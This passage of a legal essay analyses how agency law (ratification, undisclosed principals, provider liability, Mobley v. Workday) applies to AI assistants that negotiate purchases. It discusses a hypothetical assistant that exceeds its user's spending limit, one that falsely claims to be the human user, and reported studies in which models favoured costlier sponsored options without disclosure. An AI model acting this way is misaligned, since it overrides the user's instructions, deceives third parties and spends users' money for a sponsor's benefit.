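Ana can also ratify the deal, which would bind her as if she had authorized it from the start. Ratifying can be in her interest. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive whose software quoted customers the wrong prices and who honored those prices.

DeMott's *Ratification* compares the power to ratify to an option. The principal can wait to see how prices move, while the third party, who thinks he already has a contract, may be turning away other customers. Several rules limit this advantage. In the United States, Ben can withdraw before Ana ratifies, but in England he cannot. In Germany, he could demand an answer, and two weeks of silence would count as a refusal. Under section 4.05, Ana cannot ratify once events have made ratification unfair to Ben, such as a storm that doubles the work the roof needs.

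She also cannot ratify only the parts she likes. She cannot accept the new roof and reject the last $1,400 of the price, and if she ratifies the contract, she also takes on the legal consequences of the false rival bid that helped to produce it.

Ratification requires knowledge of the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Ratification*, refers to "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of all relevant events. In Crocker's case, the supplier argued that closing one's eyes to the obvious was enough, but the court required full knowledge of the material circumstances. Under section 4.06, an exception to the American rule, someone who realizes she is missing details and approves anyway can bear the risk of what they turn out to be.

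Whether Ana has ratified a deal can depend on how the assistant words its notifications. If she replies with a thumbs-up to a message that reads "Roofer booked for Friday", she has probably not approved a price of $9,400, because she could reasonably have thought that the assistant had stayed under her limit. If the message included the price and the deposit, the same thumbs-up would probably be enough. She learns nothing from a notification she never opened, and the assistant's access to the details should not count as her knowledge. Otherwise, she would come close to ratifying every unauthorized deal just because the assistant made it.

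According to DeMott, a principal who learns all the material facts and stays silent does not consent by silence alone. A court may infer consent if earlier dealings gave the principal reason to know that the third party would take silence as approval, or if the principal keeps the benefit of the deal. Ana and Ben have no earlier dealings. If Ana knows the price and watches Ben's crew work for two days, she has probably ratified the contract. If she comes home from a trip to find the roof finished, she cannot return it, and continuing to live in the house is very weak evidence that she consented.

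Version A raises a technical difficulty because section 4.03 allows ratification only if the actor was an agent or claimed to be one. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a case about unwanted text-message advertisements in which this rule prevented ratification because the marketer was not the defendants' agent. An assistant that signs as Ana does not claim to be anyone's agent. Ana could avoid the problem by telling Ben that she accepts his price, which would create a new contract if he still wanted the job.

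### What Ana owes

Ana's position on the $9,400 contract depends on the doctrine and on how the assistant presented itself:

| Doctrine | Version A: signs as Ana | Version B: says it is Ana's AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent authority | A poor fit, because Ben sees only Ana, but ordinary contract law probably binds her at $9,400 | Probably binds her at $9,400 if Ben relied on her account and an advance deposit |
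| Estoppel | Seldom needed, because she is probably bound already | Makes her liable for Ben's reliance if she was careless or knew and kept silent |
| Ratification | Uncertain under section 4.03, but she can make a new contract by accepting the price | Binds her at $9,400 if she approves it knowing the material facts |

If Ana is bound and Ben finishes the roof, she owes the remaining $7,400. If she cancels before he starts, he can claim his lost profit and his expenses, but not the full price. Suppose the job would have cost him $6,500, and he has already spent $700 of that on a permit and on metal flashing that fits only her roof. His profit would have been $2,900, so with the $700 he has lost $3,600. He already has her $2,000 deposit, so she owes him another $1,600.

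A court applying estoppel might award Ben only what he lost by relying on the deal, so he would keep $700 of the deposit and return $1,300.

If none of these doctrines applies and Ben has not started work, he probably has to return the whole deposit and bear the $700 loss, since he cannot recover it from the assistant as he could from a human agent. If he has finished the roof, he can still seek payment for the benefit Ana received. CSX made this kind of claim against Recovery Express and lost because it had no evidence that Recovery had gained anything from the railcars. Ben could point to the roof, but a court would probably award its reasonable value, which might be less than $9,400.

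## Undisclosed principals and undisclosed AI involvement

Ben knows Ana's name in versions A and B. In version C, the assistant tells him it acts for a client but doesn't say which one, and in version D, "Sam Reed" never mentions a client. The common law has allowed both kinds of secrecy for more than two centuries. It protects the third party mainly by making the go-between personally liable, which gives Ben little protection when the go-between is software.

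These rules were designed for cases where the customer is hidden. In version A, Ben knows who his customer is, so the rules are a poor basis for a duty to reveal that an AI is writing, even though they deal with concealment.

### Who is a party to the contract

The rules are easiest to follow with a human agent. Suppose Ana authorizes her neighbor, Sam, to hire Ben, and Sam agrees to $7,900, which is within her limit. The Restatement classifies the case by what Ben knows when he makes the contract:

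| What Ben knows | Classification | Is Ana a party? | Is Sam a party? | Closest version with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam is acting for Ana | Disclosed principal (section 6.01) | Yes | No, unless he and Ben agree that he is | B |
| Sam is acting for someone he will not name | Unidentified principal (section 6.02) | Yes | Yes, unless he and Ben agree that he is not | C |
| Nothing about any principal | Undisclosed principal (section 6.03) | Yes, unless the contract excludes her | Yes | D |

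Sam is liable in the last row because the third party thought the contract was with the person who now claims to be an agent, as H2O's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) explains. Ben may have asked other tradesmen whether Sam pays his bills, and he should not lose Sam as a debtor because of an arrangement he knew nothing about. If Ben knows there is a client but not who it is, he cannot check whether the client will pay, so the law presumes that he is relying on Sam.

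Sam does nothing wrong by keeping Ana's secret, but he will owe Ben the price himself. According to a Texas practice guide, *Chapter 3-12 Agency Actions*, an agent has to disclose his status to avoid liability on the contract. Telling Ben the next day does not release Sam.

If Ben later discovers Ana, he has a second person to sue. In England he must choose between her and Sam, and the choice is final, as Lord Sumption noted in the UK Supreme Court's *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London Limited and others* (2018). Under section 6.09 of the Restatement, however, he can pursue both until one of them has paid. If Ana sues him, he can generally use any defense he would have had against Sam.

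Buyers often have good reasons to hide their identity. In the mid-1960s, Disney's agents bought about 27,000 acres of Florida land for roughly $5 million without naming Disney, because its name would have raised the price.

The doctrine is still hard to reconcile with contract law, which normally requires each party to show the other an intention to make a deal. Ben never showed Ana one. Lord Sumption wrote that the rule survives "on account of its antiquity rather than its coherence". In *The Undisclosed Principal Doctrine*, Dempster (2022) discusses an explanation based on a remark by Lord Justice Diplock. In an ordinary commercial deal, an agent may assume that the other side is willing to deal with anyone the agent represents, unless there are signs to the contrary. Dempster objects that this accounts for only half of the contract, since the hidden principal has not shown the third party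 any intention either. In *Squaring Undisclosed Agency Law with Contract Theory*, Barnett (1987) thinks that the law is mostly sound and the fault lies with theories that base every contract on a promise.

Secrecy can also prevent the principal from suing for negligence. London's Playboy Club requested a bank reference for a gambler through an associated company so that the bank would not learn its purpose. The bank vouched for him up to £1.6 million, although he had no account there at the time. His checks bounced and the club lost £802,940. The Supreme Court held that the bank owed the club no duty of care, because it had taken on no responsibility toward a business it knew nothing about. By the same reasoning, if Ben carelessly told Sam that Ana's rafters were sound, Ana might be able to enforce the roofing contract in England but not sue Ben for negligence over that statement.

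### When the third party can refuse

Suppose Ana refused to pay Ben for a job years ago, and he has sworn never to work for her again. Under section 6.11(4), he can cancel the contract if two conditions are met:

1. Sam falsely told him that he was not acting for anyone else.
2. Sam or Ana had notice that Ben would not have dealt with her.

Silence about Ana is not enough under this rule, and a lie is also not enough if neither of them had reason to think Ben would object to her.

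The kind of contract matters more in the English cases. In *Said v Butt* (1920), a man who had made accusations against the management of a London theatre wanted to attend a first night. The theatre refused to sell him a ticket, so he had a friend buy one without saying who it was for. The managing director turned him away. The judge held that the man had no contract with the theatre, because a first night was a special occasion at which the management cared who attended. Under section 6.11(4), the theatre would probably have needed to show that the friend had lied.

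*Dyster v Randall* (1926) reached the opposite result. A man wanted to buy building land from a company that distrusted him, so he had a friend buy it in the friend's name. The judge held that the man could enforce the sale because the friend had told no lie and the buyer's personal qualities were not important to a simple sale of land. The judge distinguished *Said v Butt*, but under his reasoning it would rarely apply in ordinary business.

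The Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from Hong Kong, took a similar approach to insurance in *Siu Yin Kwan v Eastern Insurance* (1994). In September 1983 the sailing ship *Osprey* sank in a typhoon, killing eight of its nine crew, according to SCMP's *Osprey case decision by Law Lords*. The families of two of the men each won $242,000 in compensation from the ship's owner, Axelson. They then pursued the insurer, whose policy did not name Axelson. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Siu Yin Kwan and another v. Eastern Insurance Co. Ltd* records that the named policyholder had signed the proposal form without mentioning that it was an agent. The Privy Council held that Axelson was covered as an undisclosed principal, so the families could claim. The employer's name made no difference to the insurer, and the contract was not a personal one like a commission to paint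 a portrait.

A third party who was deceived can sometimes choose to keep the deal. In the New York case *Kayton v. Barnett* (1889), the sellers had said they would not sell to the defendants, and a go-between assured them he was buying for himself. After learning the truth, the sellers could still make the defendants pay. The treatise chapter *Rights And Liabilities Of The Principal Where The Agency Is Undisclosed* adds that the defendants could not have enforced the contract themselves.

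Ben could also use his paperwork to exclude hidden customers. Dempster gives examples of courts refusing to let a principal sue because the contract described the agent as the "owner" or "proprietor". A line in Ben's quote describing the signer as the owner of the house might keep Ana from suing him. But a term that excludes a principal's rights can also exclude her liability, so Ben might be unable to claim from Ana if Sam had no money.

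### Acts that the hidden principal had forbidden

Section 6.03 makes an undisclosed principal a party only if the agent had actual authority. Apparent authority is not a substitute, because Ben could not have believed that Sam represented someone Ben had never heard of. If Sam had agreed to $9,400, Ana would not be a party under section 6.03.

*Watteau v. Fenwick*, an English case decided in December 1892, offers Ben another route. Humble had sold his beerhouse, the Victoria Hotel in Stockton-on-Tees, to a firm of brewers and stayed on as manager. His name remained over the door and on the license. The brewers allowed him to buy only bottled ales and mineral waters, but over several years he also bought cigars and Bovril on credit from a supplier. When the supplier learned that the brewers owned the business, he sued them.

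The brewers' lawyer argued that they had never presented Humble as their agent, so the supplier had to prove that Humble had real authority. Mr. Justice Wills disagreed and held them liable for everything that such a manager usually has authority to do. Otherwise, he reasoned, a hidden principal could defeat every such claim by showing that it had secretly limited the manager's authority. He compared the brewers to a sleeping partner, who owes the firm's ordinary debts regardless of what the partners have agreed among themselves.

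Few English decisions have had such a poor reception. Rogers's *A Case harshly treated* (2004) collects the criticism. Lord Justice Bingham said that he would be "extremely wary of applying this doctrine, if it exists". In 1990, the British Columbia Court of Appeal declared that the doctrine was not the law of that province. Critics also find the comparison with partnership weak.

English courts have not overruled *Watteau*, but they now describe the undisclosed principal doctrine in terms that are hard to reconcile with it. In *Siu Yin Kwan*, Lord Lloyd said that an undisclosed principal may sue and be sued on contracts within the agent's actual authority. The Court of Appeal drew attention to the requirement of actual authority in *Berge Bulk Shipping PTE Ltd v Taumata Plantations Limited & Ors* (2025).

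The Restatement keeps a version of the *Watteau* rule. Under section 2.06(2), an undisclosed principal may not rely on instructions that reduce the agent's authority below what a third party would reasonably have believed it to be if the principal had been disclosed. This reasonable-belief test limits the principal's liability. The previous Restatement used a broader idea, inherent agency power, for cases with neither actual nor apparent authority. DeMott explains in *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine* that this risked making a principal liable even when the third party had notice that the agent lacked authority.

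Section 2.06 also applies a form of estoppel against an undisclosed principal who knows what the agent is doing and does not warn the third party.

The result in *Watteau* seems right even if its reasoning is weak. The brewers chose Humble, profited from the beerhouse and left his name over the door. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, argues more generally that people should not escape the consequences of their choices by acting through agents. Rogers also quotes George Cohen's warning that, without a rule like the one in *Watteau*, hidden principals could hire agents with no money, disown the agents' contracts as unauthorized, and secretly share the proceeds.

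*Keighley, Maxsted and Co v Durant*, a House of Lords decision of 1901, is hard to reconcile with *Watteau*, and its facts are close to Ana's. A grain-trading firm had authorized a merchant, Roberts, to buy wheat for himself and the firm up to a set price. He agreed to pay more than that and bought in his own name, though he privately meant to share the wheat with the firm. The firm approved the purchase the next day, but neither buyer took delivery, and the seller sued the firm for his loss.

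The House of Lords held that the firm could not ratify Roberts's contract because he had not claimed to be making it for anyone else. Lord Shand distinguished a real agency, which a party can prove in court, from "an intention locked up in the mind of the contractor". Lord Macnaghten, as quoted in legalguide.ie's *Principal & Third Party*, objected to basing obligations on "undisclosed intentions".

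One could try to reconcile the cases on the ground that Humble ran the brewers' whole business, while Roberts made a single purchase. On that distinction, an assistant hired to find one roofer looks more like Roberts. The Restatement is less strict about ratification, because section 4.03 covers anyone who acted as an agent, even secretly.

### When "Sam Reed" does not exist

In version D, the doctrine at first seems to fit well. Ben thinks he is dealing with Sam Reed and does not know that Ana is the principal. The assistant has exceeded her $8,000 limit, so Ben would rely on section 2.06(2). A court would have to ask how much authority he would reasonably have believed the assistant had if he had known about Ana. That is essentially version B, in which she probably owes $9,400 if the deposit arrived before the deal.

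But sections 2.06 and 6.03 apply to "an agent", and a program is not one. The definition of apparent authority also refers to an "other actor", which might include software, but neither section uses that phrase. A court could apply the rules by analogy, though it would have to adapt other parts of the doctrine. For example, the English test quoted in *MSH Ltd v HCS Ltd* requires the agent to have intended to contract on the principal's behalf. With software, a court would probably look instead at Ana's instruction and the record of the task.

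The tool argument is a simpler solution. If the assistant's messages are Ana's own, "Sam Reed" is a false name that Ana used, whether she knew it or not. People can make contracts under false names. In *King's Norton Metal v Edridge* (1897), a swindler ordered goods on the letterhead of a company he had invented. The English Court of Appeal held that the sellers had contracted with the writer of the letters, whatever he called himself, although they could have cancelled the contract for fraud if they had acted in time. Ben could likewise treat the person behind the Sam Reed emails as his customer.

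Either way, he has lost the doctrine's main safeguard. With a human Sam, he can always sue the person he thought he was dealing with, even if he never learns about Ana. DeMott describes an agent as an extension of the principal who keeps a separate legal personality, and that separate personality gives the third party someone to sue. The assistant has no legal personality, so the third party cannot sue it.

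Ben therefore has to find Ana and connect her to the contract. In *Berge Bulk*, a shipowner tried to hold three New Zealand timber companies liable for promises that an insolvent shipping company had made in its own name. The Court of Appeal started from the presumption that people who sign in their own names contract for themselves. To prove a hidden agency from conduct, the owner had to identify conduct that made sense only if the shipping company had been acting for the timber companies. The owner failed, partly because the shipping company had been set up to carry these risks itself.

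Ben should have an easier time, since nobody can seriously argue that Sam Reed was contracting for himself. Ben also knows the roof's address, and the provider probably has logs linking the messages to Ana's account. If she had ordered a digital product instead, the seller might have only an email address and would need a court order to learn more.

Cohen's warning about agents with no money applies particularly here. A dishonest principal who wants a human front has to find someone, share the proceeds, and trust that person to keep quiet in court. It would be much more convenient to invent a person, who would cost nothing and own nothing. This is a good reason for American courts to apply section 2.06(2) to assistants, and perhaps for English courts to be less wary of *Watteau*.

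Version C has the same gap, because the assistant cannot be a party to the contract, as a human agent for an unidentified principal normally would be. But Ben knows he is dealing with software acting for someone else, so he can refuse to order shingles until he learns the principal's name.

### Writing in someone else's name

Version A, in which the third party knows who the principal is but not that an agent is involved, does not fit any of the Restatement's three categories. An H2O chart sorts cases by whether the third party knows the principal's identity and whether it knows that the agent is an agent, and it labels this combination "Not possible".

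A third party can know who the principal is without knowing that an agent is acting, as routinely happens when a secretary answers letters in an employer's name. The undisclosed principal doctrine has no rule for this situation because the third party already has the right person to sue. The older law on signing for another person is a better guide to undisclosed AI involvement.

When someone signs another person's name at that person's direction, the law usually treats the signature as that person's own. American courts call the signer an *amanuensis*, or scribe. In *Estate of Stephens* (2002), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to a deed that a daughter had signed in her father's name. She stood to gain from the deed, so the court required proof that she had only carried out his decision.

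Even a will can be valid if someone else signs it. The Uniform Probate Code, a model law that many states have adopted in some form, lets another person sign in the testator's name at the testator's direction and in the testator's conscious presence. The Code does not require the will to mention the helper, but Arkansas requires the helper to add their own name and state that they signed at the testator's request.

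In English practice, it is also polite for people to disclose that they are signing for someone else. In *London County Council v Agricultural Food Products* (1955), Lord Justice Denning thought that they should add "p.p." and their initials. The court nevertheless upheld a notice to quit on which a subordinate had written the name of the council's valuer.

If Ana had typed "Tell Ben yes to $7,900" and the assistant had sent an acceptance signed "Ana", it would have acted as a scribe. But the assistant settled on $9,400, and *Estate of Stephens* shows that the scribe rule does not extend to someone who makes the decision. This difference affects whether Ana authorized the message or is responsible for it anyway, but it does not create a duty to tell Ben who drafted it. A human secretary who negotiated in Ana's name would raise the same questions about authority, and agency law would not require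 the email to name the secretary.

Some acts are exceptions because the law or a contract does not allow a person to delegate them. Under section 3.04(3), an agent's performance of such an act does not count as that person's own. Ana cannot send anyone to take her driving test or swear an oath for her. A contract can also require one person's own work. If Ana were a structural engineer and Ben paid for her personal opinion of some rafters, an opinion written by her assistant would not be what he had bought, even with her name on it. These exceptions do not affect the roof, since Ana only has to pay for it and let Ben in, and he does not care who enters the card number.

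Some transactions require an agent to have written authority, and many states apply this rule to land sales. Under section 3.02, if Ana had a human agent sell her house without the required document, she would generally not be bound, although she could lose that defense if her own conduct had led the buyer to rely on the agent's authority. Here too, the purpose is to confirm that Ana gave permission, and the buyer may already know that an agent is involved.

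The most important exception is misrepresentation. A person can generally cancel a contract if they justifiably relied on a false statement of fact in agreeing to it, and the statement was fraudulent or material (likely to influence a reasonable person). Silence counts as a false statement only in limited circumstances, such as when someone fails to correct an earlier statement that has become misleading.

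When an email ends with the name "Ana," Ben can probably infer only that she stands behind it. People have long sent letters drafted by secretaries, lawyers and spouses, so a signature doesn't guarantee that the signer chose the words. But the email might also say, "I climbed up this morning and the flashing looks fine," when no such inspection happened. If Ben lowers his price because of that sentence, he has relied on a false statement about the roof.

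The assistant could also lie about itself. Suppose Ben writes, "I don't make deals with bots. Is this really Ana?" and the assistant replies, "Yes, it's me." Ben has shown that the answer matters to him, so he could have a good argument for canceling. If he had asked only out of curiosity and would have accepted the same price from software, the lie would not have caused the contract. Section 6.11(4) has a similar rule for hidden principals. It lets the third party cancel if the agent falsely denied acting for someone and the third party would have refused to deal with that person.

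However, Ben would have to raise the subject. Diplock's remark about commercial deals suggests that people may assume others don't care about such things until they learn otherwise. Amazon has told Muse users that it does not accept unauthorized AI agents. A small roofing business has probably given no such notice, and many roofers would be glad to have the work.

### The argument for a duty to reveal the AI

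One could still argue that the law of undisclosed principals supports a general duty to disclose AI involvement:

1. When an agent hides its principal, the third party is mistaken about who is on the other side of the contract.
2. Agency law considers that mistake serious enough to require disclosure.
3. A third party who does not know that an AI is writing makes the same kind of mistake.
4. Agency law therefore supports a duty to reveal the AI.

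Hiding a principal leaves the third party mistaken about who the other party is, but agency law does not generally require anyone to correct the mistake. An agent may keep the principal secret and accept liability for the contract, and the third party usually has to perform even if the principal's identity is unwelcome. The court would have decided *Dyster* differently if secrecy had been a breach of duty.

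This flaw could be repaired by claiming only that agency law gives people an incentive to disclose, and that a legislature could reasonably go further. The argument would still fail, because not knowing that an AI is writing is a different kind of mistake from not knowing about a principal. In version A, Ben is right about who his customer is, whose house he will work on and who has to pay, and is wrong only about who chose the words. Identity was important in *Said v Butt*, but the case does not support the argument because the theatre was mistaken about who its customer was.

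Version D does not support the argument, even though Ben is wrong about both, because revealing the AI would not solve his main problem. If Sam Reed admitted to being software acting for a client, Ben would be in version C, still without the client's name. If the email said instead that Sam Reed was acting for Ana, Ben would know whom to sue, even if he still believed that Sam was human. The doctrine therefore gives a good reason to name the user but almost no reason to disclose that Sam is software.

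A supporter of disclosure could appeal instead to a broader principle, that whoever benefits from concealment should bear its consequences. Agency law applies something like this when it makes the secretive agent liable. In version A, the equivalent would be to hold Ana to the message as if she had written it herself, which ordinary contract law probably does already. Laura Mack could use the same principle to stop her landlord from disowning its AI's emails, but it would not have helped her recognize, when she read them, that no one in the office had written them.

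## Whether the provider is the user's legal agent

Ben can sue the company that runs the assistant, although he cannot sue the assistant itself as he could a human go-between. The provider is a legal person with assets, so a court could treat it as Ana's legal agent and the assistant as the provider's equipment, like the computer system a travel agency uses to book flights.

One group of researchers seems to have changed its mind about whether the provider is the user's legal agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, concluded that the provider was the only plausible legal agent. A later paper by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argues that none of the companies involved fills the role by itself. The anonymous submission appears to be an early version of this paper, since it is on Inyoung Cheong's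 website and the two share several passages.

### Assent, benefit and control

Ana shows her assent by signing up and assigning a task. The provider's assent is fairly easy to find too. Chang (2026) points out in *Algorithm as Agent* that under the Restatement an agent need not communicate its consent to the principal, so performing the service can be enough. Meta went further when it advertised that Muse could negotiate on users' behalf. A clause in the terms of service denying any agency would help a provider, but under section 1.02 the parties' label does not control whether an agency relationship exists.

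The provider could reply that it agreed only to supply software. Its employees know nothing about Ana's roof, and a phone company does not become her agent by carrying her calls. This reply is convincing for an email program, but less so for a service that chooses the roofer, settles the price and pays the deposit.

Whether the provider acts on Ana's behalf depends on what it has undertaken to do. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives three examples:

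- An airline's own assistant books a flight for a customer. The customer is only a third party.
- A fictional literary agency, LitAI, uses AI to pitch a new author's manuscript to publishers. LitAI is the author's agent.
- The coding assistant Cursor updates a user's blog. There is no agency, because Cursor works under the user's name.

The reason given in the Cursor example is doubtful, since a secretary also writes in an employer's name. But the contrast with LitAI is useful because LitAI sells representation, while Cursor sells a tool. A provider that advertises bargaining and buying is somewhere between them.

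Control is harder to establish. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) argues that the common law is unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on providers, because a principal must exercise direct control over the agent's actions. That overstates the requirement, which is only a right of control. According to the Restatement comments that Chang quotes, a principal can have this right without ever using it, and without having a say over the agent's professional judgment. Ana has such a right because she can change her instructions or end the job.

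Ana cannot change the model's training or the provider's standing instructions, and she usually cannot see them. Cheong and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle, and describe control as divided among the company that trains the model, the one that hosts it, the one that builds the assistant, and the user. But a client of a large brokerage cannot rewrite its internal rules either, and the brokerage can still be her agent. Cheong and colleagues also acknowledge that human agency often involves organizations and subagents, and that the law treats each link in the chain as a separate relationship between a principal and an agent. On that approach, Ana's agent would be the company she signed up with, and the model's maker would be that company's supplier. If she ran open-source software on her own computer, there might be no company acting as her agent.

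A provider that sells a general-purpose tool is therefore probably not the user's agent, but one that offers to negotiate and buy for people, and runs the assistant on its own servers, plausibly is, though a court could reasonably decide either way.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

An American court has allowed a claim to proceed that a software company, Workday, was its customers' agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

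Federal discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the federal district court for the Northern District of California dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group even if nobody intends it. According to Chang, Judge Rita Lin reasoned that employers had delegated a traditional function, rejecting applicants, to Workday's tools, which were "participating in the decisionmaking process" and not just applying the employers' criteria by rote. She contrasted them with a spreadsheet program, whose maker would not be an agent even if an employer used it to filter out everyone over forty.

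The alleged agent in the order was Workday, the company. Descriptions of the order are sometimes imprecise about this, as when the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit writes that Workday's AI tools could function as the employer's agent.

In May 2025 the judge let the age claims proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can join, and Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July 2025 she extended the case to features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. Workday argued in January 2026 that the age-discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, HR Dive reports, but she ruled against it. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that in June she allowed claims under California law, partly because Workday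 allegedly designs and runs the tools from that state. On 6 July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, Law360 reports. These rulings let the case continue but did not decide whether Workday had discriminated or was anyone's agent.

Chang argues that *Mobley* rests on the common law of agency. In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that when Congress uses a common-law term without defining it, courts should normally assume the common-law meaning. If "agent" has the same meaning in the discrimination statutes as in the Restatement, *Mobley* is also evidence about whether Ana's provider is her legal agent.

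The Workday order is fairly weak evidence that a provider is the user's legal agent. The judge asked who had been given the employer's job of choosing applicants, which suits a statute meant to reach whoever makes hiring decisions. The judge did not need to decide whether Workday could bind employers to contracts or owed them loyalty. Chang acknowledges a gap on control, since employers cannot inspect or supervise the software's decision rules, and fills it with a new label, "Functional Control Inversion", which means that employers keep the right to reconfigure or cancel the service but hand over the moment-to-moment decisions. That may be a good reading of the Restatement, but the label comes from Chang, not the judge.

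California's employment regulations show how far a legal definition of "agent" can depart from the common law. Since October 2025, they have defined an agent as anyone who acts for an employer, directly or indirectly, to exercise a function the employer traditionally exercised. The passage Chang quotes does not mention control or consent. Chang treats the regulations as support for the common-law theory, but a regulator might have written the same definition to avoid the difficult parts of the common-law test.

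Chang's proposed boundary, which depends on who holds the power to decide, is still helpful for assistants. A journalist who asks ChatGPT a question and judges the answer remains the decision-maker. An employer has handed the decision over if its software rejects applicants before anyone reads their files. Ana handed over the choice of roofer and, within a limit, the price. If the assistant had brought her three quotes to choose from, its provider would look much less like her agent.

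### What Ben could claim from the provider

If the provider were Ana's agent, Ben's best claim in version B would be for breach of the *implied warranty of authority*. Under section 6.10 of the Restatement, someone who claims to make a contract for another person implicitly promises that they have the power to do so. If they don't, they must compensate the third party, including for the benefit it expected from the contract. Riedl and Desai explain that this rule saves third parties from having to verify every agent's authority.

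The warranty covers the power to bind, which includes apparent authority. If Ben can hold Ana to $9,400 on that basis, the provider has not broken the warranty, even though the assistant ignored her limit. A warranty claim therefore matters only if Ana is not bound.

It would also not normally be for $1,400. On the earlier figures, Ben expected a profit of $2,900 and has spent $700 on a permit and flashing. Suppose, for a finished roof, that a court values the work at $8,600. The totals, counting any deposit Ben keeps as a payment by Ana, would be:

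| Situation | Ana pays Ben | Provider pays Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is bound and cancels before work starts | $3,600 | Nothing |
| Ana is not bound and cancels before work starts | Nothing | $3,600 |
| Ana is bound and Ben finishes the roof | $9,400 | Nothing |
| Ana is not bound and Ben finishes the roof | $8,600 | $800 |

Ben ends up with the same amount whether or not Ana is bound. The provider would owe him exactly $1,400 only if he finished the roof and the court valued it at $8,000.

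Section 6.10 has three exceptions. Ben has no claim if Ana ratifies the contract, if he knew the assistant lacked actual authority, or if he had notice that nobody was warranting its authority. A provider could easily use the last exception by adding a disclaimer to every email. The disclaimer would also give Ben a reason to check with Ana, so it might weaken his argument that the assistant had apparent authority.

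The warranty fits version A poorly, for the same reason that ratification does. The provider would be worse off in versions C and D, because it would normally be a party to the contract, like Ana's neighbor in the earlier example, and Ben could sue it for the price itself. "Sam Reed" would be a false name for a real company, so Ben would have the protection he lacks when the go-between is only software.

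### What the provider would owe Ana

If the provider were Ana's legal agent, it would owe her obedience (section 8.09) and care (section 8.08). If Ana had to pay Ben $9,400 for a finished roof, she could therefore seek the extra $1,400 from the provider, though the provider might argue that she had received a roof worth the full price. If she cancelled and owed Ben $3,600, she could seek all of it, because an obedient agent would not have made the contract.

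The provider would gain an important right under section 8.14, which generally requires a principal to reimburse an agent for authorized payments and for losses that the principal should fairly bear. If the assistant had hired Ben for $7,900 under the name Sam Reed, and Ben had collected the price from the provider, the provider could recover the $7,900 from Ana. It could not expect her to cover a loss caused by the assistant ignoring her limit.

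Treating the provider as an agent would therefore shift most of the cost of an overrun to the provider, whoever paid Ben first. This gives providers a reason to resist such treatment in their terms of service. *Agents Aren't Agents* lists arbitration clauses, bans on class actions and caps on liability as common ways to narrow users' remedies. The paper also warns that a provider can require a user to approve what an assistant has done, and then treat a bad result as the user's own decision.

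Contract terms can reduce an agent's duties only within limits. Section 8.06 allows a principal to consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but the agent must act in good faith and disclose the material facts. The consent must also cover either a specific transaction or a specified type of transaction that the principal could expect in the ordinary course. A statement that the company "may have commercial relationships" would probably be too vague. Ben has not agreed to Ana's terms of service, so those terms cannot remove his claim under the warranty.

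### Steering that the user never sees

The rules on authority do not help Ana if the assistant stays within her limit but chooses a roofer for the wrong reason. Suppose Ben offers to do the job for $7,900 and another roofer, Carla, offers equally good work for $7,200. A home-repair website that lists Ben but not Carla pays the provider $400 for each job booked through it, and the provider has told the assistant to prefer listed roofers. The assistant hires Ben. Ana is bound because the price is under her $8,000 limit, and she may never hear about Carla.

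It is technically easy for a provider to make an agent put the provider's interests ahead of the user's. Companies usually give a language model a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. Riedl and Desai note that OpenAI's published rules for its models in February 2025 ranked the platform's and developer's instructions above the user's. That order makes sense for a shop's own chatbot, which can properly decline to discuss a competitor's products. But it could lead a personal shopping assistant to buy an item for $450 when it was available elsewhere for $425, because the provider had a deal with the more expensive seller.

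A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty (section 8.01). Section 8.02 also bars an agent from taking a material benefit from a third party in connection with the transaction. Ana could seek to recover the $700 she overpaid. Even if Ben had been the cheapest roofer, she could try to make the provider give up the $400. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that a disloyal agent may lose its own fees for the period when it was disloyal.

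Loyalty can also conflict with non-financial motives. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, an assistant pays more for a phonograph because the seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, a cause the model learned to value in training. Many users might approve, but the assistant would be spending their money on a cause they had not chosen.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to recommend one of two flights. The system prompt encouraged but did not require the models to favor a sponsoring airline, whose ticket cost almost twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poorer. The models often failed to disclose the sponsorship.

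The experiment shows that a provider could not rely on those models to refuse such instructions, but not that any provider gives them to a personal assistant. Companies have since released newer models.

Users may have a simple defense. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a user's request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them, except when the sponsored products were harmful. But a user has to think of asking, and someone who has delegated the whole purchase may never see a recommendation to question.

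In two experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 participants chose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI assistant, without knowing that a fifth of the books were sponsored. Persuasion by the assistant nearly tripled the rate at which they chose sponsored books.

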